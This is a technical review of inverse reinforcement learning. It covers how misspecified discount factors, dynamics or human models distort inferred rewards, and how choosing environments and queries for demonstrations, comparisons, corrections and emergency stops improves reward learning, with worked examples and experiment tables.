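The table assumes that the learner is right about the discount factor and the dynamics that the demonstrator plans with. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner is wrong about either, nearly every natural model loses even the weaker guarantee. Their result left open whether a small error might do only a little damage.

To find out, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, defined a distance between rewards. They remove differences that never affect behavior, such as potential shaping, rescale both rewards to length 1, and take half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. With a discount factor that is wrong by any amount, however small, the learned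 reward can be at least 0.5 away from the intended one. The same holds for the dynamics. (Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated. By their formula, unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, but 0.5 is still a large error.)

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A traveler can take a direct road worth 1 or a detour in two stages. Under the intended reward, the first stage gives −180 and the second gives 200. The traveler's discount factor is 0.90, so the second stage is worth 180 at the start, the detour is worth 0 overall, and the traveler takes the direct road. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91, which would make the detour worth 2. It concludes that a traveler with the intended reward would have taken the detour, so it rejects that reward. It might instead infer that both stages of the detour have a reward of 0. An agent that plans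 with this inferred reward and a discount factor of 0.91 would take the direct road, although the intended reward favors the detour at that discount factor. If the learner assumed 0.901, an error of only 0.001, stage rewards of −1,800 and 2,000 would have the same effect.

For the dynamics, Skalse and Abate use a grid that wraps around at the edges. Every step on firm ground goes where the walker intends, but on slippery ground a step to the right lands straight to the right or on one of the two diagonals to the right, each with probability 1/3. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for each of these outcomes, while another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both rewards reverse the signs for steps to the left. On slippery ground, a step to the right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. On firm ground, it earns 1 under the first reward and −1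 under the second, so the two rewards are exact opposites there. They are a distance of 1 apart, so any reward the learner infers from behavior on slippery ground must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

A designer could separate these two rewards by having the walker cross firm ground as well, but only if the walker knows that the ground is firm. A walker who believes it is slippery will step to the right under either reward. The learner therefore needs to know what the demonstrator believes about the environment's dynamics, which may differ from the real dynamics that the designer knows.

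Small changes in behavior can also reverse the inferred reward. If a person who slightly prefers the left of two options chooses it 50.5% of the time, a bias that lowers this to 49.5% makes the learner infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are possible under every model in which behavior changes continuously with the reward. Ruling out very small rewards does not solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward look large without affecting behavior.

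These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to prove them. Skalse and Abate note that a learner could do better if it had prior knowledge that excluded the bad pairs. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, so an error in it does no harm. But a learner that excludes rewards this way risks excluding the intended one as well.

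*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to wider classes of policies. It also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for conditions that guarantee such an improvement. They measure how wrong the model is by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to the probability the model assigns it, averaged over the actions the person takes. The divergence is zero if the model is right. If a person makes the better of two moves 90% of the time and the model assumes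 95%, it is about 0.02.

Their first theorem covers any environment with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, and any set of demonstrations. It shows that a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead the learner to a very wrong reward. They construct this demonstrator by changing the model only in tiny intervals around the exact actions in the data.

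In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward favors low numbers when a parameter θ is close to 0 and high numbers when it is close to 1. The person's θ is close to 0, but the person greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The data contain a single choice, 1, so the learner infers that θ is close to 1. The theorem's lower bound on the squared error is half of the largest squared distance between two candidate parameters. In general the bound can be only a quarter of that squared distance, because the learner's estimate may lie in the middle of the range. Hong and colleagues consider such a failure unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

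Their second theorem limits the damage:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The error is the distance between the learned and intended values of the reward's parameters. The average is over the states the person visits. The number c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a parameter of the reward, to bend downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. The curve therefore has no flat stretches, and once an action's probability starts to fall as the parameter rises, it keeps falling.

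The reasoning is simplest with unlimited demonstrations. The learner scores each candidate reward by the average log-probability that the model gives to the person's actions under that reward, then picks the candidate with the highest score. The person's true action probabilities would get the highest possible score, and the intended reward scores lower than that by exactly the divergence. The chosen reward can therefore score higher than the intended one by at most the divergence. By log-concavity, a reward at distance d from the chosen one scores at least (c/2) × d² lower, so for the intended reward d² is at most (2/c) times the divergence. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the error is at most 0.2. Halving this limit requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. With few demonstrations, chance adds further error.

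Log-concavity can fail in simple environments. Hong and colleagues give a grid of nine cells where going up from the center is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The ban on flat stretches also excludes an ordinary CoinRun level, where a parameter for how much the player values the coin relative to the end of the level has no effect on behavior. No positive c satisfies the condition there, so the theorem gives no bound. The guarantee therefore applies only to environments that already separate the candidate rewards.

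For a person with false beliefs about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence:

average divergence ≤ 2 × A × R × Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here A is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and Δ measures the false belief. Δ is the largest sum, for any one state and action, of the differences between the next-state probabilities the person believes in and those the learner assumes. Halving Δ halves the bound, but the multiplier on Δ is 75,000 with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the values in the paper's grid experiment. The paper also proves a similar bound for a wrong discount factor.

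### Checks with simulated and human players

Because the bounds are so loose, the experiments are better evidence of how large the errors are in practice. Hong and colleagues used three grids of 8 by 4 cells, each with a goal worth 3, a waypoint worth 1 and lava worth 0. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer the goal's value from 64 possibilities between 1 and 4. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, so they headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safer to reach. Others discounted the future too heavily and preferred the waypoint. In both cases, the error in the learned value grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

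They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the pad was in, using 10,000 observations. They repeated each test with 10 datasets. Some demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning to play.

For the test with human data, 10 people played a version of Lunar Lander with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as the demonstrator. The learner began with a model of a near-optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed the imitation program into that model. As the model came closer to the human data, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell.

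This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The final model was the same program that served as the demonstrator, so it was bound to be right. The new finding is that the error shrank along the way, with no sign that a small mistake in the model caused a huge one in the reward. All of these experiments also had only one unknown number, so the canceling reward terms and opposite rewards in Skalse and Abate's examples were unlikely to arise.

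### Where the results conflict

Hong and colleagues agree with Skalse and Abate that a demonstrator very close to the assumed model can lead to a very wrong reward. Their results about the discount factor seem to contradict each other because they make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the demonstrations best and that behavior responds to every change in it, and their bound shrinks as the error in the discount factor does. Skalse and Abate prove that any such error can be disastrous, but they allow any reward, including those with large values that almost cancel.

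Suppose the only unknown is the value of a goal ten steps away, and the true value is 3. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90 would infer about 2.7. The same mistake had a much larger effect in the traveler's case because the learner also had to infer the costs and payments along the way.

Skalse and Abate also measure errors differently from Hong and colleagues, who use the distance between parameters. They object that this distance can be misleading. Doubling a reward changes its parameters a lot without changing which policies are better, while a tiny reward and its negative have parameters that are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

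Researchers still disagree about what to expect with real people. Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will lead to better rewards, while Skalse and Abate think that guaranteeing accurate rewards in real situations may be prohibitively difficult. Hong and colleagues are probably right about tasks where a few numbers describe the intended reward and each visibly affects behavior. Neither the bounds nor the experiments justify the same confidence for a reward with many unknown parts.

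*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) extends the optimistic kind of bound to cases where people compare recorded runs and part of the environment's state is hidden. The bias from errors in estimating the hidden state shrinks with the square root of those errors, so halving the bias requires cutting the errors to a quarter.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose among several environments. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They calculate a curvature for each environment, which plays much the same role as c, and the learner asks for demonstrations in the environment whose curvature adds the most to what it already knows. If the model of the demonstrator is right, the learner's worst loss across the available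 environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds of demonstrations.

If the model is wrong, the guarantee gains an extra term, proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal behavior under the assumed model. The guarantee also requires that some reward close to the intended one explains the demonstrator's behavior. If the learner misjudges how random the demonstrator is, for example, the learned reward still ranks behavior correctly, but the trained agent inherits the demonstrator's randomness. Choosing environments well reduces the error from ambiguity, but the error from the wrong model can remain however many demonstrations the learner requests.

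## Simulations that choose environments for demonstrations

Some environments reveal far more about a reward than others, so a learner that gets only a few demonstrations needs a rule for choosing the next environment. Researchers have tested several rules in simulation, with a program as the demonstrator. Because they wrote the program's reward, they can check how close the learner came to it, which they can't do with a person.

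### Choosing the environment with the highest regret

Kleine Buening and colleagues want a learned reward that still works when the environment changes. Their algorithm therefore requests a demonstration in the environment where an agent trained on the current beliefs about the reward would do worst. Because the intended reward is unknown, the algorithm estimates how badly the agent would do using the *Bayesian regret* of its policy, which is the policy's average regret over the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities.

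Each round has four steps:

1. The learner draws a sample of candidate rewards from its posterior.
2. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret, which is the best compromise between the candidates.
3. It picks the environment where even the best compromise has the highest Bayesian regret.
4. It watches a demonstration there and updates the posterior.

This is called a *maximin* rule because it takes the maximum over environments of a minimum over policies. The compromise in step 2 is easy to find. It is the best policy for the average of the candidate rewards, because a policy's expected total is proportional to the rewards it collects.

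Suppose a reward of 1 lies on one of two squares, A or B, with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.9. A designer can build a one-way corridor that runs through both squares. The agent then collects the reward wherever it is, so the regret is 0. The designer can also build a one-way fork, with A two steps down the left branch and B two steps down the right. A reward two steps away is worth 0.9² = 0.81 at the start. Whichever branch the agent takes, it misses the reward half the time and can't turn back, so the regret is 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405. The learner picks the fork, and the demonstrator's turn settles the question. (If the demonstrator takes the better branch only 95% of the time, the posterior for that branch becomes 0.95, and the regret of the fork falls to about 0.04.)

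The rule works because regret above zero means that no single policy is best for every candidate, so a good demonstrator would behave differently under at least two of them. The rule also avoids impossible environments, because if walls cut off both A and B, no policy can earn any reward and the regret is 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once the highest regret across the set of environments is 0, an agent that maximizes the average candidate reward behaves optimally in all of them. The learner may still not know the intended reward. The guarantee covers only environments in the set, and designers get no warning if they leave out one that matters later.

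### Three goals in three mazes

The first test used the maze with lava and three goal squares. Each goal was worth 1 and each lava square −1. The learner could add, remove or move obstacles, but not move the goals or the lava. It observed two demonstrations in each maze it built. After three mazes it had located all three goals and the strips of lava. Each new maze steered the demonstrator to a goal that the learner had not yet found.

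A second learner saw the same maze three times and found only the nearest goal. A third saw random mazes, in which each square had a 0.3 probability of containing an obstacle, and it also missed goals. Some of its mazes had no way through, so the demonstrations in them were wasted.

That makes the comparison look a little unfair, since anyone generating mazes at random could discard the impossible ones. On another layout, Kleine Buening and colleagues kept obstacles away from the starting corner so that the demonstrator was never walled in. The learner still had not found all three goals after eight random mazes, because the same goal is closest in most random mazes and the demonstrator keeps walking to it.

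The maze results are individual examples, but a more abstract test with 50 states provides averages. In that test, the learner saw one demonstration per round, and the researchers tried out the reward it learned in 500 other environments. Over five repetitions, choosing the environments worked better throughout the ten rounds than drawing them at random or staying in one. Even in the original environment, it worked slightly better than learning from that environment alone.

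### Chosen and random environments in control tasks

Sampling from a posterior takes too long when the task is to control a simulated robot. For such tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a cruder algorithm, ED-AIRL (the version for small mazes is ED-BIRL). It infers one reward from the demonstrations in each environment visited so far and treats these rewards as equally likely candidates. It also infers a best guess from all the demonstrations together. It then chooses the environment where an agent trained on the best guess loses the most reward, averaged over the candidates.

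The inference method is *adversarial IRL*, or AIRL. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from an agent's and converts the classifier's output into a reward, while the agent trains on that reward until its moves are hard to tell apart from the demonstrator's. To combine several environments, ED-AIRL fits one shared reward and a separate potential-shaping term for each environment. The shaping terms can absorb whatever helps to explain behavior only under one environment's dynamics, and the algorithm discards them at the end.

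The tasks were a continuous-movement maze and locomotion with four simulated bodies (Swimmer, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant). For each task, the researchers made 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 held-out ones by adding walls to the maze or changing gravity and the body's proportions. Every method received 50 trajectories. For methods that used several environments, the trajectories were spread over five of them (ten for the maze). For the others, all 50 came from the original environment. The researchers then trained a new agent on each learned reward in the held-out environments. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the demonstrator's.

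| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | Original environment only | Plain imitation (better of two methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −6 |
| Ant | −86 | −95 | −97 | 75 |

Chosen environments scored higher than random ones on the held-out mazes (71 against 53) and Swimmer (69 against 53), but lower on Hopper (52 against 56) and HalfCheetah (35 against 40). Even the two wins could be due to chance, because each score is an average of only five or ten runs. The 18-point gap on the mazes has a standard error of about 12, and the 16-point gap on Swimmer has a standard error of about 13.

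The evidence for using several environments is stronger than the evidence for actively selecting them. On Hopper, randomly chosen environments raised the score from 34 to 56, with a standard error of about 6. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that active selection significantly improves the robustness of learned rewards. Their results in small mazes support that, but on the Hopper and HalfCheetah control tasks, most of the gain came from using several environments rather than from active selection.

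Plain imitation, which copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward, easily outperformed the other methods on Swimmer. The same strokes evidently work under different gravity and with a different body. The imitators even scored higher than the demonstrators trained for the altered environments, so those demonstrators cannot have been optimal. On Ant, every agent trained on a learned reward did worse than a random policy. Other researchers had already found that AIRL fails on the standard version of Ant, and choosing better environments did not fix the problem.

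The benefit of changing the environment is clearer in the rewards learned in the continuous maze, where the agent has to collect three targets in any order. In the original maze, the demonstrator always took the right-hand target first, then the middle one, then the left one. AIRL learned to reward that order, so its reward would penalize an agent for collecting the other two targets if a wall blocked the right-hand one. ED-AIRL's reward did not favor any order. The 20 demonstration mazes included one where the agent could not move, so all behavior looked the same. ED-AIRL avoided that maze in all five runs, as well as one that closely resembled the original.

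More demonstrations in the original maze did not noticeably improve AIRL's reward. ED-AIRL, which moved to a new maze after every five trajectories, kept improving up to about 25 trajectories and then leveled off at around 65% of the demonstrator's performance. (These figures are for the demonstration mazes.)

This procedure takes a lot of computing. In each round, for every environment it considers, the learner must train one agent on the best guess and another on each candidate reward. The number of candidates grows by one per round, so m rounds with |T| environments take O(|T|m²) policy optimizations. Five rounds, with five environments considered in each, required about 70 complete training runs and took between half a day and a day on one machine. The maze, with ten rounds and ten environments considered in each, needed about 540 runs. To reduce computation, the learner considered only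 a random five or ten of the 20 environments in each round, so it often could not pick the best one.

According to the paper's appendix, all the demonstrations came from programs, although the paper describes its demonstrators as human experts. In the small mazes the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, as the learner assumed, so the learner's model of the demonstrator was not misspecified. In the control tasks the demonstrators were agents that the researchers had trained on the true reward, separately for each environment and for the same number of steps, whereas a person who has just been put in a rearranged maze has had no such training.

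### Less uncertainty or less regret

A designer can also look for the demonstration that would most reduce the learner's uncertainty, even if reducing it would not improve the agent's behavior. In *AMBER*, Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (2024) generate environments for demonstrations by maximizing an entropy objective. They report that their algorithm finds informative environments efficiently and improves reward learning.

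Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use *information gain*, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty from one more observation. Their learner only chooses where the demonstrator starts, but the same formula works for choosing the dynamics:

information gain = average of [log P(demonstration | reward) − log P(demonstration)]

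The average is over the candidate rewards and the demonstrations each would produce. The first probability is conditional on one candidate, and the second is averaged over all of them. In an ordinary CoinRun level, each demonstration is as likely under "get the coin" as under "go right", so the difference is 0. In the fork with A and B, a demonstrator who chooses correctly 95% of the time provides 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to settle the question.

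A simpler rule, proposed by Kweon and colleagues in 2023, selects demonstrations where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues showed how this can fail using a small grid with a jail in one corner that nobody can leave. All five actions have the same effect in the jail, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks each of them 20% of the time, and further observation doesn't make the next action easier to predict. The simpler rule therefore selected a demonstration from the jail every time, and the learner learned nothing. Information gain avoids this failure because it subtracts the randomness that would remain even if the learner knew the reward.

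In the simulations, the learner learned more from a whole run than from a single action, but it learned even more from single actions in separate states if it could ask about as many states as a run contains. The better choice depends on which is easier for the demonstrator. Driving in a simulator for a minute is probably less tiresome than labeling hundreds of unrelated snapshots.

Reducing uncertainty and reducing regret often, but not always, lead to the same choice of environment. For example, suppose a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 could be shown either of two forks. At the first, the learner knows that the walker prefers the left road, but not whether it is better by 1 or by 3. At the second, one road is better by 0.2, but the learner doesn't know which.

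| Environment | Regret of the best compromise | Information from one choice |
|---|---|---|
| First fork | 0 | 0.07 bits |
| Second fork | 0.1 | 0.007 bits |
| First fork, with a detour that makes the left road worth 2 less | 0.5 | 0.16 bits |

If only the two original forks are available, a learner that maximizes information picks the first. The walker takes the left road there 73% of the time if it is better by 1 and 95% of the time if it is better by 3, so each choice is evidence about the reward. But the agent should go left in both cases, so this evidence doesn't affect what it should do at that fork. A learner that follows the maximin rule picks the second fork, where taking the wrong road loses reward. However, the walker takes the better road there only 55% of the time, and the learner would need roughly 270 choices to identify it with 95% reliability. High regret at a fork means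 that it matters which road is better, but demonstrations there may still reveal this slowly.

Adding the detour makes the left road either 1 worse or 1 better. The agent's best action then depends on the unknown number, and the walker's choice is more informative, so both rules rank this environment above the other two. The rules are therefore most likely to give different rankings when the designer has few environments to choose from.

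Kleine Buening and colleagues defend regret by arguing that uncertainty about places no good policy would visit is not worth a demonstration. This is sensible if the set of environments is complete. But if the agent may later face an environment that the designer didn't think of, knowing whether the left road is better by 1 or by 3 could be useful. Such uncertainty also matters when researchers want to know the reward itself, for example when they study what motivates an animal.

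A second paper, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), tries to combine the two aims. Its rule maximizes information gain only about whether each of the agent's current actions is optimal, nearly optimal or a serious mistake. On a grid of 100 cells with random rewards and only two possible starting cells, a version that gave more weight to cells the agent would visit often had removed all regret after 50 queries, and clearly did better than maximizing information gain about the reward. Without the weighting, the new rule did about as well as the old one. On a grid of 64 cells where the agent could start anywhere, the two aims led to similar results, probably because nearly every cell mattered.

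The same paper warns that choosing the state with the highest regret can select the wrong question when the person demonstrates only a single action. Suppose an agent passes two junctions, each with two exits. The exits are worth 2 and −2 at the first junction and 10 and −10 at the second, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Guessing gives an expected regret of 2 at the first junction and 10 at the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected regret from the first junction onward is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and from the second it is 10. The learner would therefore ask about the first junction, where the answer reduces expected regret by only 2, instead of the second, where it would reduce it by 10. The maximin rule avoids this problem because it asks for full demonstrations, and one starting at the first junction would show both choices.

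Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018) proposed a rule of this kind, based on a near-worst case instead of the average. Bajgar and colleagues consider it a strong option despite the example, and on the 64-cell grid the rule roughly matched their own.

They also prove the first guarantee for this kind of learner with a noisy demonstrator. The expected number of queries until the agent is probably close to optimal is at most

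4 × ln 3 × A³ × (A − 1)⁴ × S² / (δ × (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

with S states, A actions, a tolerated regret of ε and a tolerated probability δ of exceeding it. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both tolerances at 0.1, this comes to about 1.5 trillion queries. The experiment on the grid of 100 cells needed about 50, so the bound shows that the method eventually succeeds but is no help in planning a budget. The demonstrators in both papers were again Boltzmann-rational programs, and the learner knew their β.

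### When the learner is part of the environment

A program that works alongside a person affects what the person can do, so it can design environments by acting. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies a learner and a partner with the same reward, which only the partner knows. At the start of each episode, the learner commits to a policy, and the partner sees it and responds. This is called a *Stackelberg game*. If the learner's job is to unlock doors, for example, its policy determines which maze the partner has to walk through.

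A single environment can provably be enough to identify the intended reward when rewards depend only on the state. If the learner can create any dynamics and the partner responds optimally, there is an environment in which the partner's complete policy fits only the intended reward, apart from differences in scale and an added constant. The right environment depends on the reward, so the learner can't build it without already knowing the reward. But the learner can check a guess in one episode by building the environment that would be ideal if the guess were right.

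In the practical algorithm, the learner picks a random reward that fits every response so far and adopts the policy that would be best if this reward were correct. It then discards all the rewards that the partner's response contradicts. The learner therefore discovers its errors by acting on them, without searching for informative environments. Its average regret shrinks to zero as long as every mistaken reward that leads to poor cooperation can also produce a response that rules it out.

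In one simulation, the two agents moved a cart around a grid of 49 cells to collect three hidden rewards. The partner steered, and the learner could unlock two doors at a time. Within a few episodes, the learner did much better than one that had seen only the partner's response to a single random policy. When the partner was noisy and the learner saw single runs, more runs in the same maze helped somewhat, but runs in new mazes helped far more. Kleine Büning and colleagues did not include a learner that changed its policy at random, so the experiment is evidence for varying the learner's policy, but not for any particular way of choosing the policies.

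*Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (2023) considers a leader, such as a robot, that has a short list of hypotheses about the goals of a follower, such as a person. The leader plans its own movements to provoke a reaction that distinguishes between the hypotheses, so the follower doesn't have to volunteer a demonstration.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) uses the example of rangers who choose how to patrol and poachers who respond. The rangers want to learn what the poachers value so that they can patrol better. The paper proves that for some games, watching the response to one fixed patrol is not enough, even with unlimited data. Two different poacher rewards can produce the same response to that patrol but call for different patrols in future, so the rangers would have at most an even chance of getting close to the best one.

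Their algorithm varies the patrols according to *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the responses would change if the weights in the poacher's reward changed slightly. With two sites to choose from, Fisher information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the poacher picks the first. A patrol that leaves the poacher equally likely to pick either site is therefore about five times as informative as one where the poacher picks the same site 95% of the time. A decisive choice was best in the fork with A and B because the learner there had two opposite candidates to tell apart, whereas the rangers already have a rough estimate and want to refine it. The algorithm also favors patrols that are informative about the weights the rangers are least sure of.

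The rangers' loss compared with the best patrol shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of observed responses, so halving the loss takes four times as many observations. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no method can improve faster on the hardest games. Their guarantee requires a warm-up period whose length grows exponentially with how strongly the poacher reacts to differences in reward, although the algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none.

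This study did compare chosen policies with random ones. In a simulated wildlife reserve, over 50 repetitions, the algorithm matched or beat a learner that drew a new random patrol each time, one that drew a single patrol and kept it, and several that observed a poacher's responses to an ideal patrol. The simulated poacher reacted to each patrol as it came, but a real one who noticed the rangers experimenting might avoid the most valuable site until they stopped.

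## Simulations that choose environments for comparisons, corrections and other feedback

Few people can demonstrate how a robot arm with many joints should move, or how to carry out an aggressive driving maneuver. But people can often watch two recordings and say which they prefer, as Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Such judgments can be as ambiguous as demonstrations, so choosing the environment helps here too.

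### Each answer as a cut through the candidate rewards

Larian and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a candidate reward is a list of weights, w. Adding up the features along a run, with later steps discounted, gives the run's feature totals, Φ. If the person never makes a mistake (an infinite β in the Boltzmann-rational model), choosing run A over run B tells the learner that

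w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference in feature totals and adding the results. All four kinds of feedback lead to constraints of this form.

| Feedback | Preferred | Rejected | Constraints per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | the demonstrated action in each state visited | every other action in that state | usually many |
| Comparison | the run the person picks | the other run | one |
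| Correction | the corrected run | the robot's own run from the same start | one |
| Emergency stop | the run up to the stop, then staying put | the run the robot would have completed | one |

Suppose a robot crosses a room, and the two unknown weights are the reward for a step on the rug and the reward for a step on bare floor. The direct path has 2 rug steps and 4 floor steps, and the path around the rug has 8 floor steps. The person prefers the path around. Ignoring discounting, the difference in features is (0, 8) − (2, 4) = (−2, 4), so

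−2 × w_rug + 4 × w_floor ≥ 0

If the penalty for a floor step is 1, the penalty for a rug step must be at least 2. On a graph with one axis for each weight, this constraint is a straight line through the origin that rules out the half of the candidates on one side.

Asking about the same two paths again would not rule out any more candidates, but a designer could move a table so that the path around the rug takes 12 floor steps. If the person now prefers to cross the rug, the difference is (2, 4) − (0, 12) = (2, −8), so a rug step is at most as bad as 4 floor steps. The two answers leave a wedge of candidates about 12.5 degrees wide, or 3.5% of the original set.

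### What no feedback in one environment can reveal

Suppose there is a third weight, for steps beside a radiator, and the rug squares in this room are exactly the squares beside the radiator. Every run then has as many radiator steps as rug steps. Adding 5 to one weight and subtracting 5 from the other changes no run's total, so no comparison, correction, demonstration or emergency stop in this room can determine the two weights separately. Feedback from a second room with a rug away from the radiator could distinguish them.

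Larian and colleagues prove the general version. If two runs in a second environment differ in their features by an amount that is not a linear combination of the differences between runs in the first, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback in the first environment but not in the second. To construct this reward, they shift the intended weights in a direction at right angles to every difference in the first environment but not to the new one. The shift changes no preference in the first environment, and a large enough shift reverses a preference in the second.

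Layouts also differ in how tightly they constrain the weights. Larian and colleagues generated 200 random 2-by-3 grids with two features and worked out which rewards fit all the optimal demonstrations in each. These rewards formed a thin wedge in some grids and a large region in others. Even with only six cells, a designer who picks an environment without checking may therefore get one that constrains the weights poorly.

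### Demonstrations first, comparisons in the limit

After five random queries in one small grid, demonstrations left the fewest candidate rewards, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge of them.

With unlimited feedback, the order changes to comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Demonstrations only show that the best run beats the alternatives, whereas comparisons can also rank two bad runs or two runs from different starting points. When roadworks close the commuter's best route, the learner needs to know how the other routes rank. An emergency stop only compares a run with its own beginning, so it reveals nothing about features that don't occur in that run.

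The proof that comparisons do best in the limit relies on the other three kinds of feedback being special cases of comparing two runs. It gives little information about realistic budgets. Larian and colleagues describe comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the budget grows, but in their measurements demonstrations stayed ahead at every budget from 1 to 20 queries, though comparisons had nearly caught up by 15. Each demonstration or comparison counts as one query, although a comparison may take a person much less time.

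### Picking environments first and queries second

Larian and colleagues' algorithm, *Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching*, begins by listing every distinct constraint that any feedback in any training environment could produce. It then works in two stages:

1. It picks the environment that offers the most constraints not yet covered, and repeats this until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
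2. Within those environments, it picks the query that adds the most uncovered constraints, and again repeats until it has covered them all.

Suppose environment A offers constraints 1 to 4, B offers 3, 4 and 5, and C offers 5 and 6. The algorithm starts with A, which offers the most constraints. B would then add one new constraint and C would add two, so the algorithm picks C and never uses B. This greedy procedure is fast, but it doesn't always find the smallest set of environments.

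The researchers tested the method on 50 gridworlds of 6 by 6 cells and on 50 lava mazes. All the environments in each group shared one reward. In the mazes, it penalized distance from the goal, touching lava, being next to lava and, very slightly, each step. The researchers held out 10 of the 50 environments and repeated everything 10 times. The baseline used the same number of queries, drawn at random across the environments.

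In the gridworlds, rewards learned from the chosen queries had zero regret in the held-out environments with every kind of feedback. In the lava mazes, the regret was near zero. Rewards learned from random queries had some regret in both. Emergency stops were the weakest kind of feedback in the mazes, with an average regret of 0.188 in a map of results for all 50 mazes, compared with zero for the other three kinds. With random queries, though, emergency stops did better than comparisons, because stops happen just before the lava, while two random runs rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

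The algorithm also needed slightly fewer environments:

| Feedback | Gridworlds, chosen | Gridworlds, random | Lava mazes, chosen | Lava mazes, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The differences are mostly about one environment, so the lower regret must come mainly from which environments and queries the algorithm picks. The baseline randomizes both the environments and the queries, so comparing against it can't establish Larian and colleagues' conclusion that choosing the environments is critical. Testing a learner with well-chosen environments and random queries would have shown how much each stage contributes.

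A bigger limitation is that the algorithm, which acts as a teacher, must be given the intended reward. It uses that reward to work out which constraint each answer would produce. Suppose the penalty for a rug step is exactly 3 times the penalty for a floor step. The teacher can build one room where the person would avoid the rug only if the ratio were above 2.9, and another where the threshold is 3.1. The two answers then confine the ratio to a range of 0.2. A learner that starts with a range of 0 to 10 would need six questions to narrow it that far, even if each one halved the range.

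The results therefore show how little feedback would be enough if someone chose it perfectly, but not whether a learner could find those environments and queries without knowing the reward. Larian and colleagues used no human participants and leave noisy human feedback to future work. With strict constraints, as in the binary search, a single wrong answer could permanently exclude the intended reward.

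### Driving scenes written for a comparison

To infer an unknown reward, Sadigh and colleagues' learner composes a scene in simulated traffic and two ways for a car to drive through it, and a person picks the better one. The learner chooses the question that would remove the most candidate rewards on average, a rule called *volume removal*. If a question splits equally likely candidates in half, either answer removes 50% of them. If it splits them 90 to 10, the likely answer removes only 10% and the unlikely one 90%, for an average of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%, so the rule favors the even split. Answers reduce the weight of the candidates they contradict without deleting them, so a mistaken answer does less harm than it would under strict constraints.

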